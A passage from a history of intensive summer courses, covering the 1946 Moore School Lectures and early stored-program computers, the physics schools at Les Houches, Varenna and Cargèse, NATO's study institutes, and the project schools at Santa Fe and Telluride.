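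The memory was the hardest part to build. The sound beam in a mercury tube is very narrow, so the two crystals have to be aligned to within a few minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree). Wilkes had never made such a tube. By luck he met Thomas Gold, who had worked with mercury tubes for the Admiralty during the war and gave him a design with all the important dimensions. Wilkes built one tube to Gold's design, and by January 1947 he knew that the memory would work.

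Wilkes explained his other choices in the Computer Conservation Society's *Computer Resurrection* (1990). He wanted a machine that people could use soon, so he did not try to improve circuits that worked with a good margin. He ran the EDSAC at half a million pulses per second, although most designers were aiming for a million, because slower pulses were easier to keep apart. The main tubes were about five feet long and held 576 digits each. The full set of 32 held 18,432 digits, less than a tenth of what von Neumann estimated a versatile computer would need. Even so, the EDSAC ran its first program on 6 May 1949 and became the first stored-program computer in regular use.

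Lectures were enough for Wilkes because he already had the practical skills. He had been a radio amateur since his schooldays, spent six years on radar, and done long calculations on a desk machine as a student. He learned from the course what to build, and he already knew how to solder and test the circuits. Only one component was new to him, and for that he relied on someone who had made it work. A mathematician with no electronics could have followed many of the same lectures and still been unable to build anything.

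It is less clear whether the course made Wilkes decide to build a computer. According to the University of Manchester's account, he had already decided by August 1946. Wilkes, recalling the events 63 years later, told Anderson that he thought of trying after he heard Eckert and Mauchly talk about stored programs. He already had a laboratory, money and the EDVAC report, so he would probably have built a computer anyway, though perhaps later and with less idea of how small a machine would be enough.

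### The Navy's ATLAS

The course's effect on American codebreaking is easier to trace. James Pendergrass, a naval officer with a degree in mathematics, had spent the war breaking German submarine ciphers. The Navy's codebreakers usually ordered a special machine for each problem, which was expensive and so slow that the problem had sometimes disappeared by the time the machine was ready.

Pendergrass came back from Philadelphia convinced that one computer could handle a range of problems, and his report of October 1946 included sample programs to show how. *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry* (Snyder, 1977) describes how the Navy and the Army responded. Within a few months, the Navy was negotiating with a contractor to build a computer, ATLAS, which arrived in December 1950. The Army's codebreakers also read the report. They wrote trial programs for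 several proposed computers, visited the designers, and built their own machine, ABNER, which was working by April 1952.

Snyder was an Army codebreaker with inside knowledge of these projects, so his account of the report's influence carries some weight. But Pendergrass's supervisor had already discussed the new designs with von Neumann and others, and sent Pendergrass to find out whether they would be useful. The Navy might therefore have made the same decision a little later without the course. The logical design of ATLAS came from von Neumann's Princeton machine, which his group described in written reports.

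ATLAS also shows a weakness of learning from lectures about equipment still in development. On 23 August the students heard about the Selectron, an electronic memory tube that gave immediate access to any digit. Its makers planned to produce 200 by the end of 1946, according to the University of Manchester, but none were available by the spring of 1948. The first plans for ATLAS relied on Selectrons, but its builders had to use a slower magnetic drum instead.

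### SEAC, Whirlwind and the Manchester machine

Three of the students came from the National Bureau of Standards in Washington. One of them, Samuel Alexander, later led the construction of the Bureau's SEAC, which was running by 1950. *earliest applications*, a paper on the first codebreaking program for SEAC, dates the decision to build SEAC to August 1948, two years after the course. The Bureau had recently hired someone who had worked on the EDVAC, and it was already supervising government contracts for two other computers. The lectures probably helped Alexander and his colleagues judge those contracts, but the new employee's direct experience seems to have done more to get SEAC started.

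At MIT, Forrester and Robert Everett had been working since 1944 on a flight simulator for the Navy. They first planned to control it with an analogue computer, which represents quantities by voltages or the positions of moving parts, but this proved too slow and inaccurate. *Three from Whirlwind* credits Perry Crawford, a young engineer, with persuading Forrester in October 1945 to use digital methods. By March 1946 Forrester had persuaded the Navy as well, and the project became the Whirlwind computer. Everett attended the course that summer as an invited student, and Crawford lectured. The MIT group had already chosen digital computing before the course, and went to Philadelphia for help with circuits, memory and instruction codes.

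The course had even less to do with the computer at Manchester University. Max Newman, the professor of mathematics there, had worked with Colossus, Britain's secret electronic codebreaking machine. According to Copeland and Proudfoot's *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, he told von Neumann in February 1946 that he had decided about eighteen months earlier to try to start a computer group after the war. By August he had a grant. The class list shows that David Rees, who made his career in algebra, attended from Manchester, although the university's account names another of Newman's colleagues, I. J. Good.

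Two engineers who had not taken the course built the machine. Freddie Williams had seen an experiment at Bell Laboratories in which radar signals were stored on a cathode ray tube, the kind of screen used in early televisions. By December 1946 he had stored a single digit this way. His colleague Tom Kilburn improved the method and built a very small computer to test it. On 21 June 1948 it became the first stored-program electronic computer to work. *Historical context* calls their research completely independent of outside influence. That goes too far, given what Williams saw at Bell Laboratories, but that influence did not come from the Moore School lectures.

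### Did the lectures start the building of computers?

Popular histories often give the course much of the credit for the modern computer. History of Information's *The Moore School Lectures Inspire the Construction of Early Stored-Program Computers* says the course led to nearly all later machines adopting the EDVAC's design. The page also lists Forrester and Hurd among the "hand-picked" students, though neither had an invitation.

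The first machines give this view only limited support, because the school had invited organisations that were already interested in computers, and some of them would have built one anyway. Manchester and MIT had certainly started. Copeland and Proudfoot list five stored-program computers that were working by the end of 1949. Three were at Manchester, Cambridge and MIT, which had all sent students to the course. Eckert and Mauchly's company built the fourth, the BINAC, and the fifth was in Sydney, which had sent nobody.

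The main idea also spread in other ways. The Moore School gave copies of von Neumann's report to visitors, including the one that Wilkes stayed up to read. Alan Turing, at the National Physical Laboratory near London, finished his own design for a stored-program computer at the end of 1945. It cited von Neumann's report but was far more specific, with circuits, sample programs and a cost estimate. The laboratory sent nobody to the Philadelphia lectures, but it had a smaller version of Turing's machine running in 1950. From June 1946, von Neumann's group in Princeton also published reports on its computer, which many later builders copied. Communications of the ACM credits von Neumann's first report, the lecture notes and the Princeton reports with inspiring the first generation of designers.

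The course covered practical electronics, about which von Neumann's first report contained little. Harry Huskey, who drew up the first detailed hardware designs for the EDVAC, found the report no help with them. In Philadelphia, Eckert explained how to build adders and multipliers and how to keep thousands of unreliable parts working together, and students could question him in the afternoon. Nobody else with comparable experience was free to discuss it, because Colossus was still secret.

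The students also met other people with the same plans. More people wanted to attend than the organisers had expected, as also happened at a computing conference at Harvard the following January. *To the First Generation* attributes the excitement at these meetings to many pioneers discovering that they were not alone. Wilkes had to explain to his first engineer what a computer was, and for somebody in his position that encouragement may have helped as much as learning about the circuits.

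The students also had the advantage of hearing the material early. The lectures on instruction codes and complete machines did not appear in print until nine days after the Manchester computer ran its first program, and by then Wilkes had been working on the EDSAC for almost two years.

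## The physics schools at Les Houches, Varenna and Cargèse

In 1951, five years after the Moore School Lectures, a summer school of theoretical physics opened at Les Houches in the French Alps. It also taught mainly through lectures, but its students could practise the methods with pencil and paper. Most were already physicists, and they came to learn the physics of the previous quarter-century, which their universities had largely not taught.

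### What French students could not learn at home

Cécile Morette, who founded the Les Houches school, could not follow Niels Bohr and John Wheeler's 1939 paper explaining nuclear fission when she was a young researcher in France, according to Verschueren's *Cécile Morette and the Les Houches summer school for theoretical physics* (2019). Part of the paper needs only classical physics. Bohr and Wheeler treated the nucleus as a drop of liquid, which surface tension holds together and the electric repulsion between protons pushes apart. For a nucleus with *Z* protons and *A* particles in all, the ratio of repulsion to surface tension is proportional to *Z*²/*A*. They estimated that a nucleus would fall apart at once if *Z*²/*A* reached about 48. For uranium-238 it is 92² ÷ 238, or about 36, so the nucleus needs extra energy to split, such as the energy it gains by absorbing a neutron.

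The rest of the paper is harder. To calculate how often the push succeeds, a reader has to count the quantum states among which the nucleus can share its energy. This requires quantum mechanics and statistical mechanics, the two subjects that Les Houches taught most thoroughly in its first years.

Experimental physics was still strong in France after the war, but theory was not. In *Remembering Cecile DeWitt-Morette*, Cartier, a mathematician who later worked with Morette, blames this weakness on the school of Louis de Broglie, which rejected the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics and pursued an alternative that led nowhere. He says that France had no regular courses in quantum mechanics until the late 1960s. Morette thought that by 1958 a good number of European universities were teaching the subject properly.

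She had learned modern physics abroad, in Dublin, Copenhagen and Princeton. In Europhysics News' *Les Houches Summer School* (1969), she described the difficulties of a French student who stayed in France. Only experts could understand the original papers, guides were hard to find, and a student who wanted to see a particular laboratory's work did not know how to get in.

### A school in exchange for a marriage

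At the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the American physicist Bryce DeWitt asked Morette to marry him. She refused because he was not French. According to Physics Today's *Snapshots from the life of Cécile DeWitt-Morette* (2017), by the next morning she had decided to accept on the condition that she start a school of theoretical physics in France, to help rebuild the country. The University of Grenoble created the school on 18 April 1951, and the couple married later that month.

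The University of Michigan held summer schools with leading physicists from 1928 to 1941. Freeman Dyson attended a later one there in 1948, then arrived in Princeton in the same month as Morette and became her friend. Worcester, Faraone and Zaccai (2017), in *The Summer of 1954 and Paths to the Institut Laue-Langevin*, think his experience at Michigan soon led to her idea for the Les Houches school. Her innovation was to hold the school somewhere isolated instead of at a university. The land and old farm buildings it used belonged to a friend's father.

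Morette raised the first money, enough for one summer, from Pierre Donzelot, a senior official at the education ministry. Mitchell's *Cécile DeWitt-Morette* recounts that she took off her hat and coat to pass for a secretary, waited until Donzelot's own secretary had gone to lunch, then walked in and asked for an appointment. Verschueren attributes her success to the powerful supporters in several countries whom her upper-middle-class upbringing helped her to assemble.

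The school paid its professors 80,000 francs a month in 1951. Morette thought this was poor pay, so she also offered lecturers a mountain cottage for the whole family.

### Eight weeks facing Mont Blanc

Bryce DeWitt took part in the first Les Houches session and described it in *Theoretical Physics* (Physics Today, 1951). Students heard two lectures each morning between 9:30 and 12:30, six days a week for eight weeks, or about 96 in all. The lectures were in French or English, and nearly everyone attended, although they were optional. The three longest courses covered quantum mechanics, quantum field theory and low-energy nuclear physics. They started from the foundations but moved fast enough for students to begin independent research afterwards.

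The afternoons were free of regular lectures so that students could discuss physics with the lecturers and each other, but study groups and seminars by visitors soon filled them. DeWitt recalled little free time. Some students did odd jobs for the school to help pay their way, although scholarships covered almost 80% of the cost.

Joaquin Luttinger, who taught quantum mechanics at Les Houches in 1952, found that the students' levels varied widely. In *A Report from Les Houches*, published in Physics Today, he argued that this was an advantage, because pride would push a talented student from an isolated university to work harder beside better-trained people than any instructor could. He also warned that no summer school could replace years of daily contact with research.

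The isolation kept lecturers and students together outside class. In the early years everyone ate at a local hotel, and two people slept in an unheated hut too small for a car. At weekends the whole school went climbing. Wolfgang Pauli, already a Nobel laureate, helped plan the programme so that it dealt with real problems. Enrico Fermi came in 1954, a few months before his death. He was beginning to feel ill, but he made time for anyone who wanted to continue a discussion from his lectures.

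Students often wrote up the lectures, and the school kept typed copies. These notes were useful because there were few good textbooks, and writing the notes made students work through each step of an argument. Two students took notes in French on Dyson's 1954 lectures, which appeared in English in 2011. The school began publishing its lectures as books in 1958.

The school's certificate examination had a single question. Candidates had two days to answer it and could consult any source and talk to anyone. An oral examination followed, which presumably showed whether they understood an answer that others might have helped them find. This was closer to research than an ordinary university examination, in which students work alone from memory for a few hours.

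From 1958 each session had a special theme, because many universities now taught the basics. The themes included low temperatures in 1961, geophysics in 1962, relativity in 1963 and the physics of biological systems in 1969. Morette hoped to attract experienced physicists, whose other duties left them little time to study a new branch of physics, even when their experience would have been useful there.

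### Neutron scattering and the class of 1954

Bernard Jacrot, one of the thirty students in 1954, had recently begun neutron experiments at Saclay, the atomic research centre near Paris. Slow neutrons from a reactor typically have an energy of 25 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) and a wavelength of about 0.18 nanometres, close to the distance between atoms in a solid. The directions in which neutrons bounce off a sample therefore depend on how its atoms are arranged. Atoms vibrate with similar energies, so the energy neutrons gain or lose depends on how the atoms move.

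Léon Van Hove, a theorist who had just become a professor at Utrecht, had found a general way to relate the neutron counts to the atoms. He used a function *G*(*r*, *t*), which gives the chance of finding an atom at a distance *r* from a chosen point after a time *t*, if there was an atom at that point to begin with. A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves, turns *G* into a function *S* that predicts the scattering:

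*S*(*q*, *ω*) = (1/2π) ∫∫ e^(i(*q*·*r* − *ωt*)) *G*(*r*, *t*) d*r* d*t*

Here *q* measures the change in the neutron's momentum and *ω* the change in its energy. In a crystal, each atom stays near its own site, so *G* keeps its peaks indefinitely and many neutrons bounce off with their energy unchanged. In a liquid, the atoms drift away and the peaks fade. If they fade in about a trillionth of a second, the neutrons' energies spread by roughly 0.7 meV. The method works for any material, so an experimenter does not need a detailed theory of the sample first. Van Hove applied the same idea to magnetism, which particularly interested the Saclay group. In 1953 two American researchers had published neutron results from iron near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, and physicists were struggling to explain them.

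Van Hove's two papers on the method appeared in July and September 1954, and he brought both manuscripts to Les Houches. Albert Messiah, a theorist at Saclay, later recalled that Van Hove's course dealt with neutron scattering and was exactly what Jacrot needed. But the school's brochure listed the course only as quantum mechanics, and Worcester and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell how much the class discussed neutrons. Most of the other lectures that summer were about high-energy physics.

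Jacrot stressed how important it was that the Saclay group had got to know Van Hove. Pierre-Gilles de Gennes, who had been a student at Les Houches in 1953, joined the group in 1955 to write a thesis on magnetic neutron scattering. He thanked Van Hove for his advice. In 1964 the group published the first observation of the regular pattern of magnetic vortices inside one type of superconductor. Jacrot later became the first French director of the Institut Laue-Langevin, an international neutron research centre in Grenoble.

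Jacrot was already working on neutrons, so the school did not lead him to change fields. He could have read Van Hove's papers a few weeks later, so his main gain was probably getting to know Van Hove, whom he and his colleagues could consult when an experiment gave an odd result.

### Who came to Les Houches

Verschueren counts 200 applicants for 35 places in 1951. DeWitt gives just over 200 applicants but only about 25 students, from eleven countries, and says the school had room for no more than thirty. By either count, fewer than one in five applicants got in. Later classes usually had about thirty students. Chew (1953), in *Letters to the Editor*, reports that half of that summer's class were French and most of the others came from nearby countries, though some came from Egypt and China.

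From 1951 to 1961 the Les Houches school had 346 students and 93 lecturers. Most of the students were physicists catching up with their own subject, and many came from elite institutions, so they had good prospects anyway. De Gennes, who attended at twenty, called his time there the most important two months of his life.

A few people came to change specialty. Anatole Abragam, an authority on nuclear magnetism, returned as a student at the age of 50. Morette recalled professors who came back as students, and the reverse. A physicist who changed branches had less to learn than Max Delbrück or Seymour Benzer, who moved into biology, because the branches of physics share most of their mathematics.

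Some mathematicians also attended, including Alain Connes, who came in 1970, when the session was on mathematical physics, and later won a Fields Medal. Canal-U's *Naissance de l'Ecole de Physique des Houches* (2025) quotes him as saying that he began to exist as a mathematician at Les Houches. The school may have been a turning point for him, but he stayed in mathematics.

At least 31 of the 93 French students who attended between 1951 and 1957 held university posts by 1963. Verschueren counted them from an official list of staff in science faculties, so the figure probably misses people at research centres such as Saclay and at universities abroad. Morette wrote to Donzelot and his successor to help her protégés' careers, so some of the 31 may owe their posts to her influence as well as to what they learned in the lectures.

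### How many students won Nobel Prizes?

Verschueren finds that 3 of the 346 students and 21 of the 93 lecturers at the school's first eleven sessions, from 1951 to 1961, had won a Nobel Prize or later did so. The three students were de Gennes, Georges Charpak and Claude Cohen-Tannoudji, all French physicists who won in the 1990s. Popular accounts often overstate the number of students who went on to win, putting it at more than twenty.

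The mistake probably comes from adding the two groups together. In *The School High in the Alps* (Europhysics News, 1999), Morette counted 19 lecturers and three students from the first seven years who had later won. Two years later, Mitchell gave a total of 24 and described them all as "students or young lecturers", which could easily be misread as more than twenty students.

*Nobel Prizes and Fields Medalists*, a list on the Les Houches School of Physics website, is much longer because it includes prizewinners regardless of when they visited. Nine of its Nobel laureates first came after winning, including Richard Feynman, who won in 1965 and came in 1976. The list leaves out Charpak.

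| Source | People counted | Students | Lecturers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europhysics News | Those who came in the first seven years and later won | 3 | 19 |
| Verschueren | Those who came in 1951–1961 and won at any time | 3 | 21 |
| Mitchell | "Students or young lecturers" who later won | 24 together | |
| Les Houches School of Physics | Everyone who came up to 2023 and won at any time | 58 together, plus six Fields medallists | |

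Students at later sessions also went on to win Nobel Prizes. Kip Thorne, who attended as a graduate student in the 1960s, won in 2017, which brings the total to at least four. The full number can't be determined from the school's list because it does not separate students from lecturers.

The number of laureates among the lecturers mainly reflects whom Morette could attract. Julian Schwinger and Eugene Wigner were already leading physicists when they came in 1955, and they would surely have won their prizes without lecturing there. For students, though, the chance to talk to such people every day was one of the best reasons to apply.

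### Varenna and Cargèse

The Italian Physical Society opened a summer school at Varenna, on Lake Como, in 1953. Its founders planned it as the experimental counterpart to Les Houches, and Morette gave a welcoming address in its first year. The two schools shared lecturers and sometimes students. Fermi went straight from Les Houches to Varenna in July 1954, and the Varenna school took his name after his death that November. Jacrot attended the Varenna course on magnetism in 1956.

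Varenna did not remain purely experimental. Luzzatto and Wightman, in *The Mathematics of Quantum Theory* (1959), describe a three-week course from the previous summer that brought physicists and mathematicians together. The physicists needed help with objects such as the delta function *δ*(*x*), which is zero everywhere except at *x* = 0 and yet has an area of 1 beneath it. No ordinary function behaves like this. Mathematicians had made the idea exact by defining *δ* through its effect on a smooth function *f*:

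∫ *δ*(*x*) *f*(*x*) d*x* = *f*(0)

Quantum fields pose a similar difficulty, because the value of a field at a single point is not well defined, but its average over a small region can be. The mathematicians Lars Gårding and Jacques-Louis Lions lectured on the theory behind this to acquaint physicists with the main ideas, without expecting them to become experts in three weeks. Nearly all the physicists found the material overwhelming at some point.

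The day at Varenna was more relaxed than at Les Houches. Lectures ran from 8:30 until noon, after which everyone could swim in the lake, down a flight of steps from the villa. Tea was at half past four, followed by a seminar at five on a growing number of days. The 51 students, 14 lecturers and roughly 30 listeners stayed in hotels and guest houses around the town, so they had fewer chance meetings than participants at Les Houches, who shared a few chalets on a hillside. The organisers turned away almost as many applicants as they accepted because the room was small and they wanted speakers and audience to stay in close contact.

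Varenna held three or four courses every summer, each with its own director and subject. A physicist could attend just the relevant one, in three weeks or less. In the early years at Les Houches, by contrast, a student spent the whole summer there and learned several subjects.

The theoretical physicist Maurice Lévy founded the school at Cargèse, on the west coast of Corsica. Its starting date is uncertain. Verschueren gives July 1958, but according to a history from IESC, the scientific institute that grew out of the school, the first school took place in a villa there in 1960. In a later presentation (2025), IESC says only that Lévy established the institute in the early 1960s. There may have been a meeting in 1958, but 1960 seems the safer date for the start of the school at the villa.

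Charpak, the former Les Houches student, camped near the villa. He pressed the organisers to buy land and build something larger, and the institute gained a lecture theatre and other new buildings in 1975. Cargèse began with physics but now accepts meetings in any scientific discipline.

Les Houches has moved closer to the Varenna pattern of shorter, more specialised courses. Its summer sessions now last four or five weeks, and ENS de Lyon says they are for advanced students and young postdoctoral researchers who want to deepen their knowledge or start in a new field. Slides from 2013 by the director, Cugliandolo, describe classes of 50 students and 15 professors, with lectures from 9:00 to 12:30 and from 17:30 to 19:00. The afternoon break leaves time for discussions and walks.

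### NATO's summer institutes

In 1958 NATO decided to fund courses modelled on Les Houches. The physicist Norman Ramsey had visited the school in 1955, and by April 1958 he was NATO's science adviser and chairman of its new science committee, as Physics Today reported. NATO's council approved the programme of Advanced Study Institutes that October, according to NATO's guide to its archives.

The first five institutes, in 1959, were at Les Houches, Varenna, Naples, Corfu and Kjeller in Norway. All five were mainly about theoretical physics, which Paskin, in *NATO Advanced Study Institute*, called a strange coincidence. The programme soon covered a wider range of subjects, and by 1962 it was supporting 27 courses a year.

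NATO kept the main features of Morette's school but shortened it. According to Physics Today's *Study Programs* (1962), the conditions were that a course should last at least two weeks and include people from several countries. The grants paid for administration, foreign visitors' expenses and publication of the lectures. An organiser with a good subject and a suitable hotel could apply for a single summer without having to build a permanent school.

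The NATO courses were also at a higher level than Les Houches, which had started with young research students who could not get the same teaching at home. A British minister told Parliament that the courses were usually for researchers from postdoctoral level to professor, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 25 June 1959 vol 607 c164W* (1959). These researchers already had a field and mostly came to learn its latest results or to add a neighbouring subject.

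Political objections to Les Houches began before NATO was involved. In 1953 a communist publisher in Paris brought out a pamphlet whose title means "A US plan to take over science". It appeared during a wider campaign against Western scientific projects, including the European physics laboratory CERN. Critics feared that American money and visitors would give the United States influence over European research. The worry had some basis, since historians have since documented links between American intelligence and international science during the Cold War.

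The school's early finances do not fit the accusation well. In 1952 Luttinger wrote that the French education ministry supported it almost entirely. The school did not restrict admission to America's allies either. Glauber (1954), in *Theoretical Physics in the Alps*, lists students from Yugoslavia, India and Egypt in that year's class of thirty. Foreign money became more important later, including grants from NATO and the American Ford Foundation. Morette openly acknowledged both in 1969, alongside French, Belgian, Swedish, Norwegian and Dutch contributors. Having several funders made the school less dependent on any one government, but it could not satisfy someone who objected to military money on principle.

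Some scientists with such objections took the money anyway. One physicist wanted to start a summer institute for experimenters in particle physics, because several already existed for theorists. The usual funding agencies turned him down, and a colleague suggested NATO. As a pacifist, he felt awkward about asking, but NATO agreed to pay. After twenty years of support, he wrote in CERN Courier that NATO's science division had been generous and flexible.

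## Project schools at Santa Fe and Telluride

Teams at a project school often have to find their own methods, whereas students at Les Houches learned methods that physicists had already worked out. One project school began in Santa Fe, New Mexico, in 1988. Another has brought engineers and neuroscientists together in Telluride, Colorado, since 1994.

### The Complex Systems Summer School

The Santa Fe Institute studies complex systems, such as ant colonies, markets and brains, in which many parts interact and the behaviour of the whole is hard to predict from the parts. Its Complex Systems Summer School first met in 1988, according to the institute's *The 2018 SFI Alumni Fiesta* (2018).

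In its early years, the Santa Fe school taught mainly through lectures. In *The Santa Fe Institute's Complex Systems Summer School*, Gardiner, one of 84 people who attended in June 1997, describes eight lecture series, each a week long, on subjects from landforms to the human brain. Gardiner thought the school's greatest asset was perhaps the chance to talk to people from other disciplines. The *Report to the US Department of Energy 1998 Complex Systems Summer School* describes four hours of lectures and a one-hour seminar each day for four weeks, with the rest of the time free for discussion and laboratory projects. The 1998 class included employees of Toyota, Caterpillar and Hewlett-Packard as well as academics.

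Group projects later became a main part of the school. Everyone must join at least one, and participants propose the topics and recruit each other. Santa Fe Institute's *Summer School Group Projects* (2023) gives the four-week timetable. Participants spent the first week suggesting ideas, on sticky notes and online, and presented them all to the class that Thursday. In the second week they settled on a project and agreed on what its main terms meant, since an economist and a biologist may use the same word differently. They looked for preliminary results in the third week and gave short presentations in the fourth. The organisers recommended teams of three to six and limited each person to two projects. Lectures continued alongside the projects, and Feldman (2023), in *Closing Remarks*, counted 47 talks and five panel discussions that summer.

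### From a proposal about fossils to a paper

The proposals in the Santa Fe Institute's *Complex Systems Summer School 2019-Projects & Working Groups* (2019) range from malaria in Ghana to the supply of resources in the computer game Minecraft. One proposal, "Artificial fossilization of animal interaction networks", concerned ancient food webs, which researchers were drawing as networks with a point for each species and a line from each animal to its predators. Soft-bodied animals such as worms rarely leave fossils, so the networks had gaps of unknown size.

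The team proposed to measure the damage using food webs from living communities, where the soft-bodied animals are present. They would delete the species unlikely to fossilise and compare the result with the original. If a fish eats only worms, for example, deleting the worms leaves it with no visible source of food, and a researcher who saw only the fossils might link it to the wrong prey.

Six people signed up, from departments including earth science, anthropology and ecology. All six wrote *Disentangling ecological and taphonomic signals in ancient food webs* (Shaw, Coco and colleagues, 2021) with Jennifer Dunne of the Santa Fe Institute. The paper came out in January 2021, about a year and a half after the school. According to Cambridge University Press' *The importance of soft-bodied organisms in ancient food webs*, an artificially fossilised web loses many of the complex interactions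 between species as well as the animals themselves. Shaw told Yale's student newspaper that the next step was to reconstruct ancient webs properly (Rodriguez).

Shaw gained collaborators from several disciplines but did not change fields. He worked in earth science when he arrived, and the paper and his plans for further work were still about ancient life.

### How the teams formed

Five participants in 2019 studied the school itself. *A breeding pool of ideas* (Brown, Murray and colleagues, 2021) draws on records of 823 participants and 322 projects from 2005 to 2019, excluding 2011 because its records were poor. Classes ranged from 43 to 81 people, most of them master's or doctoral students. The most common team size was four, and only 17 projects had a single member.

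Brown and colleagues tested whether people teamed up with others like themselves. For each participant, they squared the share of collaborators from each discipline and added the squares. Someone who worked with two physicists, a biologist and an economist would score 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375, while someone who worked with four physicists would score 1. The researchers then shuffled the participants among the teams 500 times to see what scores chance would produce.

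Gender, career stage, country and university prestige made little difference to who worked with whom. Discipline had some effect. The average score for discipline was more than one standard deviation above chance in seven of the years, and more than two above in three of those. Mathematicians worked with each other about 1.6 times as often as they would have by chance. Even so, most teams combined at least two disciplines.

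The choice of topics was more lopsided than the choice of teammates:

| Discipline | Participants | Projects on its topics |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 146 (18%) | 62 (19%) |
| Social and behavioural sciences | 141 (17%) | 112 (35%) |
| Physical sciences | 136 (17%) | 11 (3%) |
| Computing | 86 (10%) | 45 (14%) |
| Engineering | 79 (10%) | 7 (2%) |
| Mathematics and statistics | 61 (7%) | 9 (3%) |

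Most of the physicists must have worked on a subject outside their own field. Brown and colleagues suggest that more people know or care about human behaviour than about technical problems in physics, and that physicists and mathematicians can apply their methods to human behaviour. A physicist who models the spread of opinions with familiar equations has tried a new subject, but may have learned little about how social scientists collect evidence.

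Brown and colleagues took the team lists from web pages that participants edited during the school, so some of the people listed may have left before the end. They also judged each person's discipline from a short biography. The final teams may therefore have been less mixed than the records suggest.

The study did not cover what became of the projects, and figures on publication are scarce. The Santa Fe Institute announced that the class of 2014 had produced more than two dozen papers and that more than half were under consideration for publication. Of the 43 projects in 2019, at least three seem to have led to journal articles. Two are the food-web paper and the study of teams. The third, *A computational exploration of resilience and evolvability of protein–protein interaction networks* (Klein, Holmér and colleagues, 2021), closely matches another proposal from that summer, and seven of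 the eight people who signed up for that project are among the paper's authors.

### Electronic nervous systems at Telluride

Neuromorphic engineers build electronic devices modelled on nervous systems, such as a chip that responds to light somewhat like a retina. They need to understand both circuit design and nerve cells, and few university departments teach both. In 1993 Terrence Sejnowski, Rodney Douglas and Christof Koch, who had already helped start the computational neuroscience course at Woods Hole, held a two-day meeting in California. According to the Telluride Neuromorphic Workshop's *History of Workshop*, the meeting moved to Telluride the next year. The US National Science Foundation paid for the first meeting and went on supporting the workshop for more than 25 years.

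*Workshops on Neuromorphic Engineering* (Sejnowski, Koch and Douglas, 1997) describes that summer's three-week workshop, which had 52 participants from fields including physics, robotics, electrical engineering and neurophysiology. The organisers accepted 35 of 59 applicants and invited some faculty members directly. They favoured people who had already shown a practical interest in the field and could teach or bring a demonstration, but they also took some promising beginners.

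The workshop occupied an old school building. The staff drove a van full of computers from California and spent five days setting up a network of 23 machines. The organisers usually scheduled two lectures each morning, because they had found that three left too little time for questions. In the afternoons participants tested circuits, learned to design chips and altered the controls of small robots. Discussion groups and project work often continued late into the night. On 4 July the participants marched in the town parade as "Neuromorphic Engineers" and won second place.

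### A locust's eye for a robot

Locusts have a nerve cell that responds to objects approaching on a collision course. Four participants in 1997 wanted to give a small robot a sensor that worked in the same way. One of them, Blanchard, had designed a method based on the locust cell, and another, Loose, supplied a retina chip. The system worked as follows:

1. The chip measured light with a grid of 64 × 64 sensors. Each sensor gradually adapted to the light falling on it, as the cells in an eye do.
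2. A cable carried the readings to a computer, using software that Loose and a third participant, Lawrence, wrote during the workshop. Identical light produced slightly different readings from different sensors, so the program corrected for each sensor's usual error.
3. The program imitated the first stages of a locust's vision. Each simulated cell damped its own activity and that of its neighbours, which removed the unchanging background and left the edges of the moving object.
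4. The program located the edges and worked out how many sensors the object covered. This number was the object's apparent size.

Apparent size is useful because it grows faster and faster as an object approaches. An object that covers 8 sensors from 40 cm away covers 16 from 20 cm and 32 from 10 cm. If it moves at 10 cm per second, its apparent size takes two seconds to double the first time and one second the next.

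The team tested the system by moving a pad of yellow sticky notes towards the chip by hand, against a cluttered background. The program detected the edges, and the calculated size rose as the pad came closer. Results were similar for objects with different contrasts, speeds and directions.

The computer read the chip too slowly, so the sensors adapted to the new light between readings and some of the signal disappeared. The team concluded that the chip itself should detect the edges, or that a robot relying on a computer would do better with an ordinary camera.

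The robot's own movement caused the other problem. When a robot turns, the whole scene sweeps across its sensors, and the program cannot easily tell this from an approaching object. A locust has a nerve connection that suppresses the collision cell in such cases. The team proposed that their robot likewise ignore its visual signal during an avoiding turn. By the end of the workshop they had shown that the sensor could follow an approaching object, but a robot that avoided obstacles by itself would need more work.

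### What continued after the workshop

Some Telluride projects continued from one summer to the next. In 1996 a few participants made the first attempts to connect vision chips to robots. They and others worked on the problem at home during the year, and in 1997 they brought systems that already combined the two. Twelve people used these systems in projects, and newcomers no longer had to start from scratch.

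The workshop also encouraged laboratories to use the same equipment. In 1997 several teams attached their chips to a small commercial robot called Koala, and many of the laboratories planned to buy one. Sejnowski and colleagues hoped this would bring some standardisation to the field. The phage workers had gained a similar advantage by agreeing on seven viruses. A shared robot does less to make results comparable, though, because each laboratory still attaches its own chip.

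Many other projects were unfinished when the workshop closed. A team that tried to connect an electronic ear to a robot ran into technical problems. Another trained a simulated nerve cell on a moving robot's camera images for about ten hours, but the cell never settled on a stable response. Researchers at Brown University and in Zurich began collaborating to find out why. The organisers wrote that both projects were continuing, but they were reporting to their funder less than four months after the workshop, too early to know how much would come of either.

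A more recent project at Telluride had a clearer result, a common format for simulated nerve networks. Researchers write these networks in several programming systems and run them on several kinds of chip, but a network made for one often does not work on another. Connecting five programming systems directly to four chips would take 20 translators, whereas connecting them all through a common format would take nine. Workshop participants devised the format and began building it, according to the acknowledgements in *Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation* (2023). UC Santa Cruz, where one of the workshop's topic leaders is a professor, describes the format as a highlight of the workshop's projects.

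### How project schools differ from bench courses

Bench courses mostly teach tested methods, but nobody at Telluride could tell the locust team whether the retina chip was suitable until the team tried it. Participants in a project school therefore get more practice in choosing a method and deciding when to abandon it than they would from prepared experiments, but less in carrying out any one procedure correctly.

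Participants also learn much of what they need from each other. Santa Fe's organisers tell them to teach their teammates a skill, and the school sets aside time for tutorials that participants lead. This gives a newcomer access to more kinds of expertise than a few instructors could offer. But a team in a hurry may give each task to the person who can already do it. The locust team succeeded partly because Blanchard brought the model and Loose brought the chip, so their working prototype does not show that either learned the other's skills.

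Students leave a yeast course able to separate spores, whereas participants in a project school are more likely to leave with a rough prototype, some unfinished code or collaborators for a paper. The collaborators may be the most valuable of these for someone changing fields, because they can keep teaching the newcomer after the school ends.

### Unfinished work, old departments and shallow knowledge

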